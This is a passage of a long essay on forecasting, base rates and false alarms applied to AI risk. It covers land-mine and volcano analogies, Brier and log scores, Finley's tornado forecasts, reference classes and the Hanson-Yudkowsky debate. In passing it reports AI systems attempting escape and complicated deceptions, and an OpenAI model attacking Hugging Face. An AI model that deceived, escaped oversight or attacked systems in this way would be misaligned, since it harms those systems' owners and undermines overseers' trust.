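Past scares give another reason to doubt the figure of 1 in 100,000. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968, when the world had three and a half billion people. Ehrlich warned that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." The famines he predicted never happened, farming became far more productive, and there are now more than eight billion people. Ehrlich had relevant training and an argument that many educated people found convincing, so in terms of the analogy, his forecast was a harmless object with wires on it.

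Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. It argues that the number of these predictions, and the similar ways in which they spread, suggest a common pattern that has little to do with how plausible any one of them is. It also says that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately. If alarms spread for reasons unrelated to their truth, then an alarm's popularity is poor evidence that it is true.

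Scott Alexander has answered the argument from past scares several times. In one post on Astral Codex Ten, he describes people who name one worry that came to nothing and conclude that the worry about AI will too. When he replies that other worries came true, and asks how they know AI isn't more like those, they seem surprised. His question is fair, but answering it requires counting both the worries that came true and the ones that didn't.

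Will Petillo checks a few doomsday predictions in a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*. He sets aside religious prophecies, which make up the vast majority of doomsday claims, and keeps those that a large share of the relevant experts supported. The fear of mass starvation was false, though he doubts that it was really a doomsday prediction. The warning about the ozone layer was true, and countries averted the damage by cooperating. Climate change would probably have been a disaster if nobody had done anything. This is a better record than Mueller's list suggests, but Petillo chose these few cases while arguing for one side. The averted disasters also count as successes only for people who trust the science about what would otherwise have happened, which is easy to do for ozone.

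Alexander makes a subtler point in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Political opponents said in 2020 and again in 2022 that Joe Biden had dementia, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong. When they said it again in 2024, Alexander ignored them because they had discredited themselves. He still thinks he was broadly right about the accusers. But an old man has roughly a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so after two years of not paying attention, Alexander should have put the chance at about 8%. When people raise the same alarm regardless of the facts, a listener should stay at the base rate rather than go below it.

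The example is less useful for AI than it looks, because doctors know how often old people develop dementia, but nobody knows how likely dangerous machines are to arrive in any given year. It still corrects the common mistake of thinking that the next object is safer because a salesman has already raised a hundred false alarms over bottle tops.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives a more radical reply, based on what Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call the anthropic shadow. If a prophecy of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will always find that such prophecies failed, however great the danger was. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Even if they may not, the argument applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich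 predicted, so his failed prediction still counts as evidence.

### Meadows and battlefields

The figure of 1 mine in 10,000 objects can also be challenged, because the rate depends on the place. A disc with wires is probably part of an irrigation system if it is in a meadow that has never seen a war, but on a former battlefield a walker should worry about a lump in the soil. *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time* makes the same distinction about fear. It accepts that people in parts of present-day Ukraine are in constant danger and may be right to feel unsafe all the time, but argues that most readers would do better to feel safe. It adds that expecting powerful AI soon does not put anyone in the position of those Ukrainians.

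The table gives the probability that an object is a mine on three kinds of ground. As before, half of all mines show a plate and wires.

| Share of objects that are mines | Plate and wires, also on 1 in 100,000 harmless objects | Plate and wires, also on 1 in 1,000 harmless objects | Only the salesman's shout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (meadow) | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 5% | 0.03% |
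| 1 in 100 (battlefield) | 99.8% | 83% | 3% |

The same disc could almost certainly be a mine on a battlefield and almost certainly not be one in a meadow. If mines were a hundred times rarer, the odds that a disc is a mine would fall by about as much as if rubbish that looks like a mine were a hundred times more common. Two people can therefore agree that AI is probably safe for different reasons, one because they think the feared kind of disaster is rare and the other because they think the warning signs are common in harmless technology. New evidence about the warning signs should sway the second person more easily.

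The best case for the objection that most things are harmless comes from Alexander, who was trying to find a sound version of an argument he rejects. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for moving from "nobody can predict what AI will do" to "it will be fine". One possible repair is that things very rarely kill off humanity, so only a strong argument should shift anyone from a very low estimate of the risk from AI. Alexander's own estimate at the time was 33%. The repaired argument is valid if human extinction is the right thing to count, but people who compare AI with other kinds of event start from very different base rates.

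### When stepping aside is worth it

A walker does not need to believe that an object is a mine to go round it. Let *p* be the probability that it is one, *L* the loss from treading on a mine, and *C* the cost of the detour. Walking straight on carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and the detour costs *C* for certain. The detour is worth it when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose that stepping on a mine would shorten a walker's life by 30 years, and that going round takes ten seconds. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so the detour is worthwhile if the chance of a mine is above 1 in 95 million. After the salesman's shout, the chance is about 1 in 3,300, which is far above that threshold, so the walker should go round. If the detour took a week, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,600. The walker should then ignore the salesman but still go round a disc with a plate and wires.

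None of this changes the probability that the object is a mine. The walker who steps aside when the salesman shouts should still believe that it is almost certainly harmless, and would mislead other people by reporting a mine. Participants in the AI debate confuse the likelihood of disaster with the case for precaution. Some treat a good case for precaution as proof that disaster is likely, while others conclude that precaution is foolish because disaster is unlikely.

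The Argument reports Yudkowsky's example of an aeroplane with a 50% chance of crashing if it takes off. Anyone would ground the plane before engineers tested it. The decision is easy at those odds, but the 50% estimate is hard to justify. Grounding one plane is also a small measure, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Justifying such a ban would require either a high probability of disaster or an enormous potential loss.

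Avoiding a supposed danger can also do harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander recalls that the fear of overpopulation led to the forcible sterilisation of millions of people, and that a truly serious global response would have been far worse. Ignoring speculative dangers prevented that outcome, but he also gives a case in which it allowed serious harm. While Covid-19 was still confined to China, the media kept reassuring people that a pandemic was speculative, and the United States was unprepared when the virus arrived.

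Alexander admits to using the rule himself. Some people say that falling sperm counts will make natural conception impossible in about 20 years, or that the loss of insects will collapse the food chain. He has not studied these claims enough to be sure they are false, and their supporters could argue that even a 5% or 10% risk would justify treating the matter as an emergency. Like almost everyone, he waits for firmer evidence. He thinks AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, but he offers no formula for deciding which dangers call for more than waiting. He relies on practical judgment, like that of someone who calls an ambulance when blood pours from their eyes but not for a twinge in the toe.

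Waiting is sensible when a warning is likely to come before the harm, as when a rope bridge creaks before it breaks. A land mine usually gives no warning, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI is more like the mine. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement, argues that people will see nothing new in each slightly more competent attempt by an AI to escape, and that a system able to kill everyone would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people stop it in time. The Argument's reviewer replies that AI systems have already tried complicated deceptions and that researchers learned a great deal from catching them. The reviewer thinks the weakest part of the book's case is the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

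If there would be no warning, people should expect a quiet period whether or not the danger is real, so quiet years would not be evidence for or against Yudkowsky and Soares's position. The case for acting at once would have to rest entirely on what people can learn about the systems in the meantime.

### Threats large enough to justify anything

The threshold *C* / *L* falls as the loss grows. If each of the world's eight billion lives is worth $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $1 trillion programme that removed 1% of the danger would then be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 800, and a $10 billion programme that did equally well would be worthwhile above 1 in 80,000. Someone who put the danger at 1 in 10,000 should therefore support the cheaper programme and oppose the expensive one. Even a firm sceptic can accept this argument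 for modest precautions.

This reasoning goes wrong when the loss has no limit. An advocate might also count everyone who could live in future and say they outnumber the living by a million to one. The threshold probability for the $1 trillion programme then drops to 1 in 800 million. Nobody can tell by studying AI whether a probability is one in a hundred million or one in a hundred billion, so the evidence no longer affects the decision. The advocate can also overcome any doubt by adding more future people. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who threatens to harm more and more people until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

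This reasoning also leads to contradictory advice. If a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will destroy humanity is a reason to stop building it, then a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will save humanity from something else is a reason to build it faster. Nobody can tell which of two probabilities that small is larger. Cegłowski is right to criticize believers here for multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers.

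It does not apply to everyone who worries about AI. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and a risk that high matters even without counting future people. Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten review that it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5–10%. A sceptic might argue for a lower figure by listing the steps that must all happen in that time: machines must surpass people, spread through the economy, and then become more powerful than humanity. Three steps with a 40% chance each give a combined chance of 6.4%, which is within Alexander's range, while six would give 0.4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many separate steps there are and whether success at one makes the next more likely. Those questions have to be answered with evidence about AI, because they can't be settled by the size of the threat or the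 number of past false alarms.

### From danger to ability

The threshold for taking precautions doesn't apply to forecasts of what an AI system can do. A forecaster who thinks a capability has a 0.03% chance of arriving next year should say 0.03%. An employer or a government may have good reason to prepare for it anyway, but the forecaster should not raise the number to encourage them. The anthropic shadow doesn't apply either, because people survive to see whether a prediction about ability came true.

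The advice to examine the object also applies to AI capabilities, and it works better for them than for danger, because anyone with access to an AI system can give it a task, while nobody can safely step on a mine to find out whether it is live. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who says that it does not matter whether AI companies lose their investors' money or whether some chief executive says something absurd: "Programming changed forever, anyway." Sanfilippo is answering the capability version of the salesman problem. His claim is about both what the systems can do and how programmers will use them, and it still needs checking. Tests of programming ability can settle the first part, whatever happens to the stock market.

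People can also agree about an ability while disagreeing about the danger. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport calls the attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model a good example of the harm to expect from AI companies in the near future, which he thinks will be "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk." He still considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he accepts that the model carried out the attack, and people forecasting capabilities only need to agree on what the model did.

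Examining a system takes more than seeing an impressive result. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology examined Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system from scratch. Google's post said the agents might have reproduced existing code, but it reported no comparison with such code and no analysis of the logs. The newsletter points out that even without direct copying, patterns memorised in training might make an operating system fairly easy to write, so the result reveals little about whether agents can create novel software. Google had not released the long prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check the claim.

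Wires are weak evidence of a land mine if many harmless objects also have them, and a working operating system can be weak evidence that agents can write novel software for the same reason. Suppose that agents with this ability would produce a working operating system half the time, and that agents able only to rework familiar code would do so a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who initially gave a 10% chance that the agents had the ability should raise it to only about 18%. Now suppose that public logs showed a design unlike any existing system, which the stronger agents would still produce half the time but the weaker ones only once in a hundred attempts. The ratio would be 50, and the same person should raise the estimate from 10% to about 85%.

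## Rules that are almost always right

Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* is about experts who rely on rules that are nearly always right but fail in the rare cases that matter most. In one example, a security guard hears noises at night, concludes that the cause is always the wind, and stops getting up to look. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it, because neither would catch a robber.

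Alexander's futurist treats technology the same way. Whenever a company says its new product will change everything, he says it won't. Other commentators sometimes fall for a scam and he never does, so he comes out best when someone adds up the scores. The words on his rock would be "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING". He applies the hype heuristic without exception. Alexander doesn't dispute the futurist's record, but objects that the futurist adds nothing to the base rate while his listeners think he has judged the product.

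### The volcano island

Alexander's longest example is an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. The Queen founds a society of vulcanologists to warn her. Some of them honestly study the lava and the smell of the sulphur, although the signs are faint. The others are cultists who secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". Now and then an honest member reports that the lava looks odd. The other honest members say they can't be sure, the cultists say there is nothing to worry about, and the volcano stays quiet. The Queen punishes the member who raised the alarm and promotes the cultists. After 500 years all the advisers are cultists, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone. At those odds, the chance of 500 years without an eruption is 61%.

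One of the two problems on the island is that the people who never raise an alarm get the jobs. False alarms are far more common than missed disasters, so over any ordinary period these people look the most accurate.

The listener makes the other mistake. Suppose the base rate makes someone 99.9% sure that a disaster won't happen. Several experts then say they have looked into it and agree, so the listener becomes 99.999% sure. Going from odds of 999 to 1 to odds of 99,999 to 1 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. The experts' agreement can be that strong only if they investigated separately. If they all just applied the rule, the listener should have stayed at 99.9%.

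The pressure to stay quiet also affects people who can see the danger. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper told her family in early February 2020 to plan for quarantine. But in print that month, she warned only that there was too much uncertainty to reassure anyone. She later said she had held back because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials.

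### Scoring the vulcanologists

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Over 1,000 years with one eruption, a cultist who says 0% every year has a squared error of 1 in the eruption year and 0 in the others, for a score of 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. An honest vulcanologist who says 50% in two years, including the eruption year, and 0% in the rest scores (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005, half the cultist's score.

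No islander lives long enough to compare the two forecasters over 1,000 years, though. Over any 20 years there is a 98% chance of no eruption, and if there is none, the honest vulcanologist can at best tie with the cultist. A single false alarm at 50% gives her a 20-year score of 0.0125, against the cultist's perfect 0.

She also has unusually good signs to work with. Suppose a vulcanologist can only narrow an eruption down to ten suspicious years in 1,000, and gives it a 10% chance in each. Her long-run score is 0.0009, still better than the cultist's. But over a 20-year career, she has about a 16% chance of looking worse than he does and a 2% chance of looking better. If each Queen replaced anyone who gave a false alarm with a cultist, there would be about a 1% chance that an honest vulcanologist still held the post after 500 quiet years.

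The logarithmic score penalizes mistaken certainty more heavily. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores below 0. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if the cultist gives an eruption zero probability and one happens, no later forecasts can make up for it.

| Forecast over 1,000 years with one eruption | Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (closer to 0 is better) |
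|---|---|---|
| 0% every year | 0.001 | minus infinity |
| One in a million every year | 0.001 | −0.0138 |
| 0.1% every year | 0.000999 | −0.0079 |
| 10% in ten years including the right one, otherwise 0% | 0.0009 | −0.0033 |
| 50% in two years including the right one, otherwise 0% | 0.0005 | −0.0014 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the first three forecasts, although the first treats an eruption as impossible and the third states its true frequency. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, shows that the score can even rank forecasts in the wrong order. For an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who always says "never" gets a better average score than one who always says 1 in 400. A forecaster still gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, so Jewson goes too far in arguing that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Serafini,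 Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, recommend choosing a scoring rule to suit the purpose, and suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

Forecasters can avoid the infinite penalty under log scoring by never saying 0% or 100%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to think it possible that they were mistaken. MacKay's mathematics department in York runs a football prediction tournament, and after it switched to log scores, some players put 100% on one result near the end and finished on minus infinity. Forecasts close to certainty also risk much more than they can gain. According to the *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points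 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

No scoring rule can show that the cultist is a bad forecaster before the volcano erupts, because 0% is the best possible forecast on either score in a quiet year. A single eruption is also little evidence about which of two less extreme forecasts is better. Serafini and colleagues calculate how many events in 10,000 observations it would take to distinguish a forecast of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 3,000. The higher forecast implies about ten events, but they would prefer it only after seeing more than 12, and the lower one only after seeing fewer than two. For the island, 10,000 years of records would probably not be enough to choose between the two forecasts.

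MacKay describes a way to pay people for forecasts of rare disasters. Each year the forecaster gives up a share of that year's normal pay equal to the stated probability. If the disaster happens, the forecaster also pays a fine, which is larger the lower the stated probability was. On the island, a vulcanologist who said 10% would give up a tenth of that year's pay, and an eruption would bring a fine of 2.3 years' pay. The fine would be 6.9 years' pay if she had said 0.1%, and 13.8 if she had said one in a million. She would earn the most on average by reporting the probability she believed. Promoting whoever has the best score doesn't work as well, because people competing for one prize have reasons to report probabilities they don't believe.

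### Finley's tornadoes

Something close to the island's problem arose in the United States in 1884. John Finley of the Army Signal Corps had begun forecasting whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts, and reported that his forecasts were more than 95% correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the full results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
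| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who had forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without studying the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's warnings were still informative. He gave a warning before 55% of the tornadoes and on only 2.6% of the other occasions, a likelihood ratio of 21. A warning from him raised the chance of a tornado from 1.8% to 28%. He lost to the rock because he had to answer yes or no, and "no" is still the better answer when the chance is 28%. If he had said 28% when he saw danger and 0.9% when he didn't, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, against the rock's 0.0182. Those percentages come from his own results, so he could not have known them exactly in advance. Gilbert and others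 soon devised measures that subtract the successes a forecaster would get by chance, and on these Finley scores above zero while the rock scores zero.

In 1887 General William Hazen ended the Army's tornado forecasting programme because he believed predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the US National Weather Service's history *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. In 1948 a tornado destroyed 117 aircraft at an Oklahoma air base. Five days later, two Air Force weathermen noticed that the weather looked much the same, and that afternoon they issued the first official tornado forecast. A second tornado hit the base within hours.

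The opposite mistake is to judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. Shortly before the earthquake, the estimated chance of a large one nearby had been roughly 1 in 1,000. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with one deliberately set 2.5 units too high. Over all the outcomes, the best forecast missed by 0.64 on average and the inflated one by 2.51. Among the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the inflated forecast did better, missing by 1.16 against 1.35. People who remember only the disasters, or only the AI breakthroughs, will therefore favor forecasters who always predict them.

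### In defence of the rock

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and forecasting, answered Alexander in *Rock is Strong*. He doubts that the futurist would win if the forecasts were scored. Flat denials score badly when something supposedly impossible happens, and Mowshowitz thinks this is fairly common. The futurist would have scored very badly on cryptocurrency, one of Alexander's own examples, if he had given probabilities each year for how far it would spread. The rule "nothing ever changes" is also ambiguous. Several countries have recently become dictatorships, so a forecaster applying the rule has to decide whether "no large country will become a dictatorship in the next ten years" is the dull answer or the surprising one.

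Mowshowitz also doubts the figure of 99.9%. A rule that perpetual motion machines don't work is right every time, because they are physically impossible. Alexander's essay has a professional sceptic who dismisses every odd-sounding idea, including several proposed Covid drugs. Nothing in physics stopped those drugs from working, and he isn't sure that she would be right even 90% of the time. Claims about AI capabilities are more like the drugs. They vary widely in plausibility, and a rule that is reliable for one group may be much less reliable for another.

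Accuracy also depends on how often someone asks the question. A former lifeguard who read Mowshowitz's post had checked the pool every 15 to 30 seconds and estimated that someone was drowning on about one check in 100,000. By that estimate, a lifeguard who was right 99.999% of the time would have let at least one child die. Similarly, if the futurist's rule that "nothing important will happen this week" is right 99.9% of the time, and each week is independent of the last, then "nothing important will happen this decade" is right only 59% of the time.

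Mowshowitz's strongest point in the rock's favour is that needless warnings are expensive. In Alexander's story, a weatherman never predicts hurricanes, and his port grows rich until a hurricane sinks the ships. Mowshowitz replies that other forecasters' warnings were evidently frequent and mostly wrong. If a warning meant only a 2% chance of a hurricane, the town may have been right to keep sailing, by the same weighing of losses as in the land-mine example. That still doesn't justify telling the sailors that the chance is zero.

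He blames the Queen for what happened on the island, because her advisers gave her what she rewarded. He says she should have worked out how often honest advisers would raise alarms, and become suspicious when the alarms stopped. He suggests that she occasionally leave something foul-smelling near the volcano in secret and see who reports it. This would expose the cultists without an eruption, which no scoring rule can do.

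Even Mowshowitz's ideal forecaster keeps the rock on the desk as a reminder not to get carried away. The rock's rule takes no effort to apply, whereas nobody has time to investigate every announcement. It is also hard to manipulate because it ignores arguments. This protects people who find false arguments convincing, as the young Alexander did with eccentric histories, but it also means that an honest engineer with good test results can't persuade them.

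Simple rules can also beat careful analysis. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a mind that ignores some of the available information can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than one that tries to use all of it. A complicated method has more parts to adjust, so when it has few past cases to learn from, it can fit their random quirks. This argument supports a simple rule only if someone has tested the rule against the alternatives, and the futurist has not done that.

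Betting markets offer some evidence that people do badly when they bet on unlikely events. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that in many such markets long shots cost more than their chances of winning justify, and that researchers have found the same on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Some baseball and hockey markets show the reverse. In *Betting on Hope*, Carlson (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that in about half of Kalshi's trading volume since the start of 2025, one side was seeking a return of at least 1,000%. Carlson thinks that many of these people are paying for a daydream. If so, their losses are weaker evidence of how well people forecast when they are trying to be right.

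The rule isn't a reliable way to make money either. In April 2026 the artist Sterling Crispin released a program called Nothing Ever Happens, which bets "No" on questions at Polymarket, another betting site. About 73% of Polymarket's questions end in "No", but Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* reports that the program loses money. Someone who pays 80 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the answer is "No" has to be right more than 80% of the time to profit. Once everybody knows the base rate, a forecaster needs other information to do better than the crowd.

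### Warnings that didn't come true

A rule that nothing will happen seems more trustworthy each time a warning is followed by no harm. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, the one with the Biden example, begins with a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and again at 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that some dose would be fatal and that nobody knew which.

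Alexander puts numbers on a similar argument about the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new kind of weapon that the United States sends carries a 2% risk that Russia will use a tactical nuclear weapon. On the other theory, the risk is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely then sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear strike. The probability of that result is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, on the first theory and 100% on the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, so the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%.

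The same arithmetic gives a very different answer when the warning is more confident. The table starts from even odds between a warner's theory and the theory that there is no risk.

| Risk per step, according to the warner | Chance that the warner is right after 3 uneventful steps | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | practically zero |

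Alexander's example of the last kind is an invented character, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Suppose a listener takes Penny to mean a 90% chance, puts the risk at almost zero himself, and thinks each of them is equally likely to be right. His starting estimate is 45%, and after three Republican victories without a dictatorship it should fall to 0.09%. As with Biden's accusers, her failed predictions are no reason to go below his own original estimate.

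A failed warning should count heavily against someone who was confident in it, and hardly at all against someone who gave it a small probability. Confident promises that fail, such as Bill Gates's successive dates for speech recognition, should also count heavily against the person who made them.

The risk may also change from one step to the next. Alexander points out that a drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, and an old man becomes more likely to die each year, but a dictatorship doesn't become more likely just because another election is held. He compares AI to the drug because he expects systems to keep getting more powerful until some are dangerous. The comparison works well for forecasts of capability if systems are improving, since next year's model may succeed at a task that last year's failed. But doctors know that every drug is toxic at some dose, while a forecaster still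 needs evidence that AI can do a given task at all, which past failures can't provide.

### How often to cry wolf

The researcher Katja Grace argues that most of a shepherd's alarms should be false. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A shepherd who had never raised a false alarm would almost certainly be waiting too long. Finley raised about two and a half false alarms for each tornado he correctly predicted, which is few by this standard.

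Grace notices that people now accuse others of crying wolf when an honest warning comes to nothing, although the boy in the fable was lying. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about an earlier GPT model. She knows of nobody who did, but she regrets her urge to say so at once, because a quick denial implies that one false alarm would have been shameful. She suspects that people who see real risks keep quiet for fear of using up their one chance to warn others.

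One reader replied that the shepherd and his neighbours have different stakes. Suppose a wolf would be a hundred times as bad for him as raising an alarm, but only ten times as bad for them as running to help. He should call them whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but they should come only if it is above 10%. If all he can do is shout "wolf", they will learn to ignore him, even when he is nearly certain. He would do better to tell them the probability and let them decide whether to come.

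Grace admits that someone who only ever says "2%" still has an excuse, because no single outcome can prove them wrong. She suggests recording many predictions and scoring them together. If fifty separate 2% warnings are accurate, we should expect about one disaster, but there is a 36% chance of none, so fifty quiet outcomes are only weak evidence of exaggeration. With 200 warnings, the chance of none is below 2%, so if no disaster has happened by then, the neighbours can fairly conclude that the shepherd has been exaggerating.

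## Which past cases AI should be compared with

The shepherd's neighbours can work out how often his warnings are right because they are all about wolves. Someone who wants a base rate for AI must first decide which past cases to count. David Manheim, who earned the title of "superforecaster" in forecasting tournaments, shows how much this choice can matter. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim (2020) asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother died at 46. A forecaster could instead count dictators, dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and died violently, though Kim is the only member of that last class.

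Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no rule picks out the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The members of a narrow class resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the base rate is less reliable. Many philosophers think the problem is fatal to the theory that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that rival theories face versions of it as well, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape the problem by calling the base rate a Bayesian prior.

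Forecasters have to choose a reference class even on ordinary questions. In 2020 Metaculus asked whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the death rate of American women aged 58, which implied a risk of about 0.3%, and thought 10% was implausibly high. Another, who described the exchange in a comment under Manheim's post, replied that natural death was not the main danger to her. To get from 0.3% to 10%, a forecaster needs either evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 or a different starting class. Maxwell lived, which had a probability of 99.7% on one view and 90% on the other, so the outcome gave little evidence about which class was better.

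### Four histories, four forecasts

People have compared AI with at least four kinds of past case.

| Compared with | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hyped consumer technologies, such as 3D printers for the home | Many worked, but daily life changed little | Little will change |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Enormous effects, spread over decades | Enormous effects, spread over decades |
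| Earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI | Progress fell short of the promises | This wave will fall short too, and human-level AI is far away |
| Past jumps in the growth of the world economy | Growth became many times faster | Another jump, after which output doubles in weeks |

Home 3D printers and electricity are mainly precedents for how people use a technology, not for what it can do. Earlier waves of AI research are direct evidence about capability. Past jumps in economic growth are indirect evidence, since output could hardly double in weeks unless machines were doing most of the work.

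The economist Robin Hanson has used both earlier AI booms and past jumps in economic growth, the two reference classes that bear on capability. In a conversation summarised by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he compared the current boom with earlier ones and saw nothing different about it. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He is better known for the comparison with jumps in growth, which suggests a much more dramatic future.

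These two forecasts could both be true if the jump comes late, or comes from something other than AI research. But they lead to very different expectations for AI over the next ten years. Both reference classes are small. Histories of AI usually list two earlier booms, beginning in the 1950s and the 1980s, and Hanson counts about four growth modes in the history of life.

### Hanson's growth jumps

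In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these comparisons in a long exchange of blog posts, which they later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

Hanson started from a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before. The table uses his figures, and the last column shows each doubling time divided by the next.

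| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 57 times |

If the next speed-up is as large as one of these, the economy's doubling time will fall from 15 years to between three and fourteen weeks. Hanson estimated a week to a month. He thought the world was perhaps already due for another jump, and would be substantially overdue in a century.

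The series measures brain size for animals, population for hunters, and economic output for industry, so it is less uniform than it looks. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance of failure at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson also compared self-improving AI with the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. Hanson argued that if any group was going to improve itself until it was far ahead of the rest of the world, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large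 community. He gave a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a self-improving AI with Engelbart's computer mouse. People who used Engelbart's tools still thought with the same brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would change the system that does the thinking. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show how much faster the AI would improve.

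### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems by how well people understand the causes. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they could predict precisely how each part would behave. For a student's essay or a building project, where there are many similar cases and planners are too optimistic, forecasters do better to use the record of past cases. He thought both methods fail when the underlying causes change. He called the best remaining option the "weak inside view", in which a forecaster thinks through the causes and draws loose conclusions, without numbers, where the arguments overwhelmingly favour one side.

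Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend, and they all thought at roughly the same speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he argued, progress should speed up, though nobody could say by how much. Extending the old curve would mean assuming that how fast the engineers think makes no difference.

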